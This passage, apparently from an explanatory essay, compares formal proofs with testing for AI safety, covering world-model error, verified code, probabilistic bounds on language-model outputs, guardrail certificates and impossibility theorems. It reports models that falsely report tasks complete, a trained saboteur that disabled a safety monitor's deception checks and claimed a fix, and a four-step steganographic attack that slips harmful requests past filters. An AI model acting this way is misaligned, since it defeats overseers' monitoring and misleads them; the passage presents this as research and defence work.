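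Abdulhai and colleagues used a language model with access to the true facts as a verifier to judge conversations. Even when the speaker's instructions seemed harmless, it detected deception in about 26% of turns. Reinforcement learning using their deception measure then produced a model with 77.6% less deception than other instruction-trained models. This is a useful result for a quick method, but a reduction measured in tests doesn't guarantee a limit on how often the model will deceive.

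The company could settle for a narrower property, for example that every sentence the chatbot quotes appears word for word in the company's published terms. An ordinary program can check this for every answer, but the chatbot could still mislead a customer by quoting the wrong sentences.

### When the assumptions are wrong

The tank's guarantee of one in a million holds only if the world model is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem in scientific reports that give a tiny probability for a catastrophe. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the report's argument is sound, the report provides only P(X | A). The total risk is

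P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the engineers left out something important, such as a second pipe that a contractor connected to the tank. The total risk then depends on how often such an omission leads to an overflow.

| Chance of overflow if the model omits something | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 5% |
| 1 in 10 | About 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 51 in a million |

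Even the lowest of these is about 50 times the proved figure. Strengthening the proof from one in a million to one in a billion would hardly change any of them, whereas halving the chance that the world model omits something would roughly halve them all. Once a proof is reasonably strong, further effort should go into checking the world model.

A second safeguard also helps if it doesn't depend on the same assumptions. Suppose a mechanical float switch cuts off all the water when the tank is nearly full, but fails 1% of the time for unrelated reasons. It would lower the total risk in the first row from about 5% to about 0.05%.

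Errors in the world model are also more likely to appear over a longer period. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step is a minute and ε is one in 100,000, this minimum is 98.6% for a day but 65% for 30 days. One remedy is to issue guarantees for short periods and renew them. Another is a runtime monitor, a program that compares events with the model's predictions. If the water rises while the valve is closed, the model must be wrong, and the monitor can switch off the pump.

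Learning the world model from data makes the chance of an omission harder to estimate. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns against inferring safety from a model's predictive accuracy alone. A model can predict ordinary situations well and still be wrong about the rare one that causes harm. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learned models whose simplifications have a measurable error that a verifier could take into account.

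The proof can also contain a mistake. Ord and colleagues thought a rate of one error per 1,000 simple calculations was not unreasonable. Proof checkers such as Lean, which check each step of a formal proof, make such errors much rarer, but people have to use them correctly. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean appear to accept a nonsensical proof of the theorem. Two parts of Lean gave different results for the same text, and this contradiction made it possible to prove any statement. The bug was outside the kernel, the small core that checks proofs. The false proof used an optional feature that also relies on Lean's compiler, and Lean's list of the proof's assumptions showed this.

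### Guarantees about weights and guarantees about outputs

A guarantee about a model's weights covers every output the model would produce for a range of inputs, so a verifier has to reason about the effects of billions of numbers to establish it. A guarantee about outputs covers one output at a time. The model produces an answer with a proof that the answer meets the specification, and a small checker rejects any answer whose proof fails, so nobody needs to understand or trust the model.

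Computer code is the clearest example. In 2026, ten AI agents wrote a version of zlib, a widely used compression program, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the program with more than 105 million automatically generated test runs, which revealed no memory errors in the verified code. This is impressive because such errors have troubled compression software for decades.

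The attempt did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part that reads archive files, which the agents had not verified. The other was in the runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs and every Lean proof assumes is correct.

A proof can also leave out something the user needs. *AxDafny* (2026) reports on an AI system that writes programs with proofs in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification. The system proved its solutions correct for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty tasks, but only six of those 52 passed the original tests after translation into Python. Of the rest, 44 ran out of time and two used too much memory. The proofs covered correctness but not speed. The newsletter Computer Things gives a simpler example, in which a function called "inc" (short for increment) subtracts one but is provably correct if the specification requires only that it turn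 one whole number into another.

The developer whose model reports unfinished tasks as complete could reject any program that comes without a valid proof that it meets its specification. False reports would then no longer matter for programming tasks with a good specification. This wouldn't make the model honest, and it wouldn't help with a meeting summary, because nobody can write the specification for one.

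Another option, between verifying a network's weights and verifying its outputs, is to extract the algorithm it has learned and verify that. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark described an automated tool that extracted the algorithm from a network trained to add numbers and wrote it as Python code. His team then proved in Dafny that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, not only those in the training data. Tegmark called this a toy example, and it may be hard to extend. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well, so describing the world may often be easier than extracting what a network has learned about acting in it.

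### The critics and the reply

Dickson (2024) challenged these ideas in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, arguing that strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats are out of reach in the near term. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who had developed a popular program for testing software, was friendlier to the tools but thought their advocates claimed too much, as he argued in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Ammann, a co-author of the framework, answered both critiques in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025).

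Both critics doubt that anyone can model the world well enough. Engineers proved that the software on the Perseverance Mars lander would not fail because of internal bugs, but the proof did not cover the hardware or the landing. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%. Living things are even harder to model. Dickson argues that to predict what a new virus would do, researchers would need to simulate a body of about 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework only moves the problem, since someone now has to show that the world model matches the world.

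Ammann replies that a world model has to be accurate but not exact. The statement that a temperature will stay below 50 can be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature, just as the tank's model left water use unspecified. To rule out infection by a virus, researchers could check whether any of its proteins can help it enter a human cell, and reject the virus unless the answer is clearly no. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

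The reply deals well with the demand for a complete simulation. But the check covers only infection, and Dickson had noted that DNA can also do harm if someone inserts it directly into a human cell. Omohundro, another co-author, suggested in the discussion below the reply that DNA-making machines should produce only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. Engineers could specify that rule precisely, though safety would then depend mostly on the board's judgement.

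The two sides still disagree about whether cautious models can be useful. If the tank's engineers assumed that the water could rise by 200 cm in a minute, their model would certainly be safe, but the company could never open the valve. Hatfield-Dodds wrote in the same discussion that it was "risible" to call useful models of this kind feasible. Another commenter asked how to build such a model of human psychology, and the only detailed suggestion was to limit how much information people receive from the AI.

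The next dispute is about specifications. Dickson doubts that anyone can define misinformation, since a genuine photograph can mislead in the wrong context and a developer can't know who will see a chatbot's answer. A comment on Dickson's post raises a similar problem for software. Programmers can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, but to prove that it never triggers an unknown bug in a stranger's database, they would need a description of every system it might contact.

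Ammann responds that engineers can list the states a system must avoid instead of trying to define everything people value. They can also require only that a simple backup controller can always take over in time. An advanced controller for the tank could then issue any command, as long as the backup could still keep the water below 180 cm by closing the valve. Ammann largely agrees with the critics that natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety, so neither side expects this approach to prove that a chatbot never deceives its users.

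Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a small model with a few billion weights is far too large for verification tools. Treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact would simplify the mathematics but ignore the real errors that rounding causes. Ammann mostly agrees, but replies that the framework doesn't seek guarantees about the weights of large models. This removes the objection for any output that the verifier can check, but leaves open how many tasks have such outputs. Hatfield-Dodds expects machine learning to outperform verified software on many tasks, which would still need other safety methods. Ammann names electrical grids, supply chains and secure hardware as promising uses, but doesn't estimate what share of valuable work they represent.

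Dickson also asks how a customer could know that a proof describes the machine in front of them, or the chatbot they reach over the internet. Ammann suggests cryptographic identification and tamper-resistant hardware. These could work, but relying on them adds assumptions that might be wrong.

The last objection is that AI help would come too late. Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs, but thinks that only superintelligence could help enough with world models and specifications. Ammann expects AI assistants to help much earlier by drafting parts of a model and looking for gaps, while people check the result. Progress on proofs has been fast. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports that AI systems produced verified programs for 27% of tasks in Lean and 82% in Dafny, usually in under 100 lines. But the tasks came with specifications, so these results are only weak evidence about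 the part that Dickson considers hardest. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that existing methods could not yet provide strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems behave.

Hatfield-Dodds was not persuaded by the reply and called the framework "vaporware", a product that people announce but never deliver. A defender answered that the paper was less than a year old and that projects funded by ARIA, a British research agency, would test the framework. Hatfield-Dodds also complained that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but argue that it is important because current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees.

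That complaint is harder to answer. Ammann's best response is that many narrow guarantees could together improve safety, because verified software and infrastructure would give a hostile person or AI fewer weaknesses to exploit. How much this helps depends on how many routes to serious harm go through systems that engineers can specify. For example, the tank's gatekeeper would stop an AI from overfilling the tank through the valve, but not from persuading an employee to connect a second pipe.

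## What can and cannot be proved about today's language models

The easiest guarantee to obtain about a language model is statistical. If the model passes n tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 3,000 such tests, this limit still allows 10,000 failures in ten million uses. To lower it to ten failures, a developer would need 3 million tests without a failure. The limit holds only if the tests are a random sample of real use. Testing 3,000 rewordings of ten scenarios provides closer to ten tests' worth of evidence than 3,000.

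Clean tests also can't show whether a rare failure is possible at all. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled responses to one prompt at two temperatures. Temperature controls how often a model picks unlikely tokens. They saw no harmful responses at 0.7 and four at 1.0. The result at 0.7 was consistent with either a zero or a small positive failure rate. At 95% confidence, their upper limit on the failure rate after n clean tests is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. This is higher than 3/n because it splits the 5% chance of error between overestimates and underestimates.

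### Searching the tree of possible responses

At every step, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token. Estimates based only on sampled responses ignore these probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the exact probability of that response, without waiting for it to appear in a sample. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) builds a verifier on this idea.

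BEAVER treats the possible responses to a prompt as a tree in which each branch adds one token. A separate checker decides whether a finished response breaks a rule. At any point, the total probability is divided among responses the checker has approved, responses it has rejected, and branches BEAVER has not finished exploring. Suppose these shares are 95%, 1% and 4%. The failure rate is 1% if every unexplored response is safe and 5% if every one is unsafe. The true rate must lie within this range, which does not depend on random sampling.

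BEAVER always explores the most probable unfinished branch next. In an example from the paper, a user asks for a command that lists the files in a folder. The checker rejects any response that contains a command to delete files or change permissions, or that includes the name of the system's password file. The model starts its answer with "ls", the correct command, 60% of the time and with "rm", which deletes files, 12% of the time.

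| Runs of the model | What BEAVER has learned | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 0% to 100% |
| 3 | Two versions of "ls", with 48% of the probability, are safe | 0% to 52% |
| 7 | A harmless "echo" command, with 10%, is safe | 0% to 42% |
| 8 | A command that deletes the home folder, with 9%, is unsafe | 9% to 42% |

The search stops there because every remaining branch has a probability below 8%, the limit chosen for the example. If the checker had rejected "rm" and "chmod" (which changes permissions) as soon as they appeared, the failure rate would have been at least 17%.

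The proof that these ranges are correct is short. Exploring a branch divides its probability among its continuations, so the total stays at 1. Every possible response is either finished or part of exactly one unexplored branch, and BEAVER never loses probability or counts it twice. Wadhwa and colleagues also proved that no verifier of this type can resolve every branch above a given probability with fewer runs of the model than BEAVER. A branch is never more probable than the one it grew from, so exploring the most probable branch first avoids all unnecessary runs.

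In a revision from November 2026, Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion weights. They gave each model 300 prompts for each of three rules, and most prompts included instructions designed to provoke a violation. They called a prompt risky if its failure rate was certainly above 10%, and safe if it was certainly 10% or less.

| Model | Toxic text: risky / safe / undecided | Insecure code: risky / safe / undecided |
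|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Qwen3 30B | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

The third rule concerned privacy. The model had to complete an email address, and the checker looked for 3,294 real addresses from the archive of the energy company Enron. Between 145 and 162 of the 300 prompts were risky, depending on the model. Some of these may reflect good guesses rather than leaks, since each prompt included five other addresses from the same domain.

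BEAVER is as fast as many quick methods. It took about 3.5 seconds per prompt for the privacy rule and about two minutes per prompt for the other rules. It worked on many prompts at once and finished each set of 300 in under 25 minutes, using one advanced chip, or two chips for the largest model.

On toxicity, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a program that sampled responses and added up their exact probabilities. Ordinary statistical testing, a different method, can also settle many of these cases with few responses. Thirty clean responses are enough for 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 10%. BEAVER's main advantage is that an unlucky sample can't make its result wrong.

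### How far a certified response is from an aligned model

For Qwen3 4B, the average lower and upper limits on the toxicity prompts were 9% and 32%. BEAVER might therefore certify that, for one exact prompt, with these weights, a temperature of 1 and answers cut off after 32 tokens, the chance that a particular toxicity classifier flags the answer is between 9% and 32%. The certificate doesn't cover a reworded prompt, a second turn of conversation or an agent that uses tools. Its usefulness also depends on whether the classifier's labels match what people mean by toxic.

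BEAVER's useful results depend on the answers being short. Suppose the most likely next token always has a probability of 0.9. The most likely 32-token response then has a probability of 0.9³², or 3.4%, which is well above the 0.1% at which BEAVER stopped exploring in these tests. After 66 tokens, every branch is below 0.1%. If the model always wrote a full page, BEAVER would finish no response, and the result would be a range from 0% to 100% unless the checker could spot violations in unfinished text. A lower stopping point lets BEAVER explore further, but with Qwen3 4B on insecure code, lowering it from 1% to 0.01% took 28 times as many runs of the model and reduced the undecided prompts from 176 to 99.

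The developer whose model reports unfinished tasks as complete could still use BEAVER by showing the model the record of a task whose tests failed and asking for a one-word answer to whether they all passed. A few runs of the model would give almost the exact probability of a false "yes". This would be a guarantee about honesty, but only for that record and question, not for the reports the model writes on its own.

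Wadhwa and colleagues combined exact results with sampling to cover more than one prompt. They drew the 300 prompts for each rule at random from a larger collection to estimate the share of risky prompts in the whole collection. For every model, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the privacy prompts in the collection were risky. This figure applies only to that collection, which deliberately contains far more attacks than ordinary use does.

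They also tested whether a model's written reasoning predicts its answer, which matters for monitors that read the reasoning. They sampled reasoning from two models and used BEAVER on the answers that followed. In the toxicity tests, when the reasoning ended with a decision to refuse, the answer was still risky in 5.8% of cases for one model and 3.0% for the other. In the code tests, when the draft in the reasoning passed the checker, the answer was risky in 22% and 49% of cases. In the cases they inspected, the draft stopped before the line with the flaw. The models were probably not hiding anything, but a monitor that checked only the draft would have missed the flaw.

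### Proving that a rare failure exists

BEAVER is poorly suited to failures with a probability of one in a million, because it explores the common responses first. Nazeri and colleagues search for rare harmful responses directly. They use 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to find a harmful direction in the model's activations, as is done for a steering vector. They then explore reasonably probable branches whose activations point in that direction.

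Nobody has proved that this direction tracks harm reliably, but the result is valid even if it doesn't. The search adds up the exact probabilities of the different harmful responses it finds, so the sum is a lower limit on the total probability of harm. If the direction is misleading, the search finds less harm and the limit is weaker but still correct. Provable approaches can therefore use an unproved shortcut to guide a search, as long as a simple calculation checks what the search finds.

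They tested the method on individual prompts with Llama and Phi models of 3 to 14 billion weights. In one test, a user asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive for a bomb. With a budget of about 1,000 tokens at a temperature of 1, ordinary sampling found no harmful response and put the failure rate between 0% and 5.2%. Using the guided search, they proved that the model would respond harmfully to that prompt at least 4 times in 10 million on average. Each experiment covered several settings and took about an hour on one advanced chip.

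For a similar prompt with Phi-4, the proved minimum probability of harm was only about 2 in 100 trillion. That shows harm is possible but would hardly affect a decision about releasing the model. The method also doesn't provide an upper limit by itself, so it can prove that a prompt is risky but not that it is safe.

The checker in these tests was a list of forbidden words, which, like many specifications, can fail to capture what it is meant to detect. In a test about hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi, the method counted responses as harmful because they named a common networking tool, even when they also warned that hacking is illegal. The probabilities are exact, but they don't measure whether these responses would help a criminal.

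Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with their own version of the guided search on 50 prompts for each of two rules. BEAVER identified more risky prompts for both models. For Gemma on toxicity, it identified 47, while the guided search identified 20. But they looked for failure rates above 10%, where exploring common responses works well. A developer worried about very rare failures might still learn more from the guided search.

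### Certificates for guardrail classifiers

A guardrail classifier has a much simpler output than a language model, since it only estimates the chance of harm. In May 2026, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues tried to prove in *Beyond Red-Teaming* that three such classifiers would catch a whole region of toxic text. They had trained the classifiers from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B.

They verified only the last step of each classifier. By then, the network has converted the text into a list of activations x, and it computes the score

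f(x) = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The numbers w₁, w₂ and b are fixed weights, and σ turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Toxic text is represented mathematically by a box drawn around the activations that 10,000 toxic examples produced in the network. Since σ always rises with the sum, the lowest score in the box is at the corner where every term is as small as possible. If that corner scores above the threshold for blocking, so does every point in the box.

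Suppose the classifier uses two activations, with w₁ = 2, w₂ = −1, b = −1 and a threshold of 0.5. In a box where x₁ runs from 2 to 3 and x₂ from 0 to 1, the lowest sum is 2 × 2 − 1 − 1 = 2. This gives a score of 0.88, which is above the threshold, so the classifier blocks everything in the box. If x₁ can be as low as 1 and x₂ as high as 2, the lowest sum is 2 × 1 − 2 − 1 = −1. The certificate then fails because the lowest score is 0.27, which is below the threshold.

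It failed for all three classifiers, even when Kezins and colleagues replaced the single box with several smaller ones. This was partly inevitable, because some of the toxic examples they used to draw the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds, so no box containing them could pass. Running the classifiers on the same 10,000 examples would have revealed these misses without any proof.

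They then replaced the boxes with bell-shaped distributions fitted to the same activations, and calculated the share of each distribution that lies above a balanced threshold and above a cautious one, which was low enough to catch all 100 toxic examples in a small test. For Llama, the two thresholds were the same.

| Classifier and threshold | Toxic texts caught, of 100 | Harmless texts blocked, of 100 | Certified share |
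|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, balanced | 86 | 6 | 55% |
| BERT, cautious | 100 | 59 | 100% |
| GPT-2, balanced | 85 | 25 | 90% |
| GPT-2, cautious | 100 | 83 | 98% |
| Llama, both | 100 | 3 | 80% |

At the balanced threshold, certified coverage ranged from 55% to 90%, but higher coverage didn't mean a better classifier. Llama's classifier was clearly the best in the test but came second on coverage, while GPT-2's had the highest coverage and blocked a quarter of the harmless texts. This is probably because the certificates are exact for the fitted distributions, which only roughly match real text. For Llama, Kezins and colleagues had to ignore the correlations between activations because the network has so many activations. The BERT filter that reached 100% also blocked 59 of 100 harmless texts, which would make it useless in most products.

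These certificates cover only one kind of harm and only the last step of the classifier. The earlier layers could turn a disguised toxic message into activations far outside the modelled region. Even a perfect certificate for a classifier would not change the alignment of the model behind it.

### Why verification is hard in the worst case

Critics of provable approaches often cite theorems about computational difficulty. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, November 2026) collects several of them. The importance of these theorems depends on whether they apply to every system or only to the hardest ones.

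Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of a neural network is NP-complete when each unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If we fix which units are on (passing their input through) and which are off (outputting zero), the whole network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check. But 300 units can be on or off in 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In practice, every known method takes time that grows exponentially with network size on the hardest cases.

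The theorem doesn't imply that any particular network is one of those cases. If many of a network's units stay on, or stay off, for every input in the range that matters, a verifier can skip most of the combinations. Katz and colleagues also built Reluplex, a tool for verifying such networks, which has shown promise on specific, limited problems. The worst case is even harder for transformers. Großmann cites a 2026 proof that verifying simple properties of an idealised type of transformer can require memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. That is a good reason not to expect a tool that verifies every transformer, but it doesn't rule out proofs about one model or a transformer designed to be easy to verify.

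*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the broader claim that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. One of Yao's arguments is that verifying safety is coNP-complete. A single harmful output, which anyone can check quickly, proves that a system is unsafe, but proving that it is safe means ruling out harmful outputs for every possible input. This asymmetry explains why BEAVER and the guided search are better at proving risk than safety. But Yao assumes that the system could have learned any pattern of behaviour on a large set of inputs, and requires safety on all of them. A developer can avoid the worst case by restricting either the behaviours the system can learn or the inputs on which it must be safe.

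Yao also argues that the set of safe systems has zero volume among all possible systems, so finding one is like hitting an infinitely thin target. But zero volume doesn't make something hard to find. The whole numbers have zero volume among all numbers, yet a program can easily produce one by rounding. Similarly, a gatekeeper that blocks every unapproved command can turn an unsafe controller into a safe one without any search.

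### Programs in general and systems that change themselves

A more fundamental limit applies to programs in general. Suppose a perfect safety checker existed for all programs. For any program M, we could write a new one that runs M and then deletes the user's files. The new program is dangerous only if M eventually stops. The checker could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) concludes that no algorithm can verify the alignment of every sufficiently general AI.

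Rice's theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program, but it allows one that approves some programs, rejects others and sometimes gives no answer. If a developer uses only programs that the checker approves, the guarantee holds, but the developer has to reject some safe programs. This is how the ten AI agents could prove their compression program correct in Lean despite the theorem.

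The theorem also doesn't apply directly to a language model with fixed weights and a limit on the length of its inputs and outputs. Such a model has finitely many possible inputs, so a computer could in principle check them all. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this for any single finite system but points out that checking can still be hopelessly slow. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁵¹⁷ possible prompts of 100 tokens. The obstacle for today's models is therefore the amount of checking rather than undecidability, and a clever proof might avoid most of that checking.

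Gumbau Mezquita replies that a guarantee for one machine doesn't extend to all possible finite machines, and that verifying all of them is again undecidable. Most developers don't need to verify all of them, since they know which model and hardware they are using. The reply matters more for a system that redesigns itself, because nobody knows in advance which system to verify next.

Gumbau Mezquita proves a separate theorem about processes that modify programs and sometimes turn a safe one into an unsafe one. For any such process, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the next modification will preserve its status as safe or unsafe. The proof treats "keeps its status after the modification" as a property of the program and applies Rice's theorem to it. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate.

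That conclusion goes further than the theorem. A program that replaces its greeting every day from a fixed list of harmless ones never stops changing its behaviour, yet anyone can prove that it stays harmless. A more capable system could likewise adopt only modifications that are proved safe. It would miss some good improvements, which Gumbau Mezquita describes as an unavoidable sacrifice. Nobody knows how large this sacrifice would be for a useful AI, and the theorem doesn't help to estimate it.

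### The filtering theorem

Filters are one of the quickest safeguards to apply, but *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones.

The proof depends on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. In one type, the solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n = p × q, where p and q are secret primes. As far as anyone knows, the squarings have to be done one after another unless the solver knows the primes, which allow a shortcut.

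For example, let p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10. Squaring repeatedly from 2, and keeping the remainder after division by 77 each time, gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and so on, and the tenth result is 16. The shortcut uses (p − 1)(q − 1) = 60. Ten squarings raise r to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. With secret primes hundreds of digits long and billions of squarings, the shortcut saves an enormous amount of time.

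The attack then has four steps:

1. The attacker creates a puzzle and uses its solution as a key to encrypt a harmful request. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits.
2. The attacker generates an innocent prompt with an ordinary language model. Such a model normally uses random numbers to choose among likely words, and the attacker supplies the encrypted digits instead. The prompt reads like any other, but its choice of words carries the message.
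3. The filter examines the prompt. It doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't tell this prompt from an innocent one.
4. The target model recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

The theorem assumes that nobody can solve such puzzles much faster than intended. Quantum computers would break this type of puzzle, but cryptographers have recently built other puzzles that may resist them.

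The target model must be able to decode hidden messages and obey them, and must tend to do so. The theorem therefore doesn't show that Claude, Llama or any other existing model is vulnerable, and Ball and colleagues admit that the model they construct may be contrived. The result is most relevant when a developer doesn't trust the model's origin, for instance because an insider may have tampered with its training. In a stronger version, the model and the attacker share a secret key. Then even a filter that runs for much longer than the model can't recognise the attacker's prompts, and the proof needs a weaker cryptographic assumption.

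A developer might try to destroy hidden messages by having the filter paraphrase each prompt. This would defeat the simple version of the attack, which depends on exact wording. Ball and colleagues show that an attacker could get around this defense by using a watermark (a hidden pattern in a text) that survives paraphrasing. Nobody yet has a watermark that provably survives every paraphrase, so this result is less of an immediate concern.

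Ball and colleagues also proved that filtering outputs can fail, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. Their proof defines harm in a way that no filter can compute in a reasonable time. A realistic case might be a plan whose damage becomes apparent only after someone carries it out. They point out that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. The result therefore doesn't affect a gatekeeper that accepts only programs with valid proofs, as long as the specification covers the harm that matters.

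The theorem thus limits what guardrail classifiers, a quick method, can achieve, as well as what can be proved about filters. These classifiers are popular because they are smaller and need less compute than the model they protect, and the attack exploits this difference. Neither testing nor verification can guarantee that a small external filter will protect every possible model. The theorem covers only filters without access to the model's internals, so it leaves open other quick methods, such as fine-tuning the model or monitoring its activations.

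A larger filter could solve the puzzle, but Ball and colleagues object that someone would then have to align the filter, and that a filter as capable as the model could replace the model. Their objection is less convincing for tasks where checking an answer takes less skill than producing it. A developer might well accept twice the computation to have a weaker, trusted model check the work of a stronger, untrusted one.

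### Whether alignment is one thing to prove

Großmann acknowledges that the worst-case theorems don't make every restricted system or property hard to verify. He also argues against treating alignment as a solvable problem on grounds that don't depend on computation. Human intentions differ between people, conflict with one another and change over time, partly because of AI. If people judge alignment by results, the verdict can change years later. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer in 2000, exactly as its developers wished. If transformers later caused great harm, people could then call that system misaligned. Großmann concludes that a developer has to fix the alignment target in advance.

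The certificates from BEAVER and the guided search meet this condition because their checkers are fixed before the search begins. The checkers can be fixed in advance because they test for something much narrower than alignment, such as whether the output contains words from a forbidden list. The objection therefore does not invalidate these proofs, but it is a strong argument against calling any of them a proof of alignment.

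Großmann also argues that aligning individual models would not be enough, because a group of aligned models can behave worse than its members. In one study the paper cites, organisations of AI agents achieved business goals better than single agents but followed ethical principles less well. Großmann acknowledges that none of the cited studies established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. Still, a certificate for one model's response to one prompt doesn't cover many copies of the model exchanging messages.

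Engineers can sometimes write a specification for the whole group of agents instead. Großmann worries that AI agents could overwhelm public agencies with applications and legal filings, each acceptable on its own. If all the agents had to submit through one small program, that program could provably limit them to 100 filings a day. For harms that nobody foresees, Großmann recommends continuous monitoring rather than one-time certification. With a tool as fast as BEAVER, a developer can combine some monitoring with some certification by rechecking the same 300 prompts after every update.

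## Weighing test results against proofs

Suppose the developer whose model reported unfinished tasks as complete has fine-tuned it, and the model no longer makes false reports in any test. The rival's release is two weeks away, and nobody can produce a proof by then that covers the reports the model writes on its own, so the developer has to decide whether the test results are enough.

Test results are probably enough when the risk is an ordinary false report from the model. But if the model manages backups and falsely reports that one succeeded, a customer could lose records that nobody can restore. A quick method can be good enough without a proof when people will notice the failures it leaves and can undo them. Otherwise, the developer needs to know how likely a bad model is to pass the same tests.

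### How the two kinds of evidence differ

| | Test results | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any behaviour that people can stage and judge, including honesty | Properties that someone can define precisely |
| Strength | An estimated failure rate | No exceptions, or a proved limit on the failure rate |
| Main assumptions | The tests resemble real use, and the judge is accurate | The specification and the world model are right |
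| A model that tries to pass | May recognise the tests and behave well in them | Can't get a false proof past a sound checker, but may exploit a gap in the specification |
| Cost | From a few hours of computing to months of work by many people | Low for checking a proof, often high for finding one |
| Time | Days to months | Seconds or minutes for one prompt, unknown for a model's behaviour in general |

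Test results and proofs seldom support the same claim, because their scopes differ so much. Both depend on assumptions, but engineers who write a proof have to state its assumptions, so an outside expert can challenge them one at a time. The main assumption behind tests is that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. This is hard to check, because the obvious check is another test, which would rely on the same assumption.

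Proofs have their clearest advantage when a model might deliberately try to pass a test. A test result depends on what the model chooses to do, while a proof that a gatekeeper blocks a command holds whatever the model intends. UK AISI calls tests for misalignment "still nascent" and considers them much harder than capability tests, because they have to establish what a model will do when it has the opportunity, rather than what it can do.

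Tests can also take a lot of time and labor. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's assessment of whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company. The assessment took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people, and produced a 60-page report. A developer with a ten-week lead would not have had time to finish it.

### The plan to put up bumpers

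Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, had already argued for relying on tests in *Putting up Bumpers* (2025). The title refers to the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutters, so that even a badly aimed ball reaches the pins. Even if a developer doesn't know how to align a model reliably, it can build enough safeguards to catch and correct a misaligned one. The plan is for early AGI systems that are about as capable as human experts.

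Bowman's central premise is that if an early AGI system is misaligned enough to cause unrecoverable harm, some known technique could probably reveal the problem first. Bowman wanted developers to use at least half a dozen largely independent methods, including attempts to provoke bad behaviour, searches of the model's activations, and monitoring after release. To evade them all, a model would have to keep its intentions out of both its written reasoning and its readable activations. It would also have to tell real opportunities to misbehave from many staged ones, without being much more capable than the people checking its work.

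Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested this premise in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one of the saboteurs disabled the monitor's checks for deception and reported that the service was fixed. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts per model, and Bowman had two hours to judge all five models without knowing which were which. He identified all three saboteurs and cleared the other two models.

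The automated auditor alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but the evidence disappeared when it averaged thousands of transcripts. The result is encouraging for audits that involve a person, though the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide.

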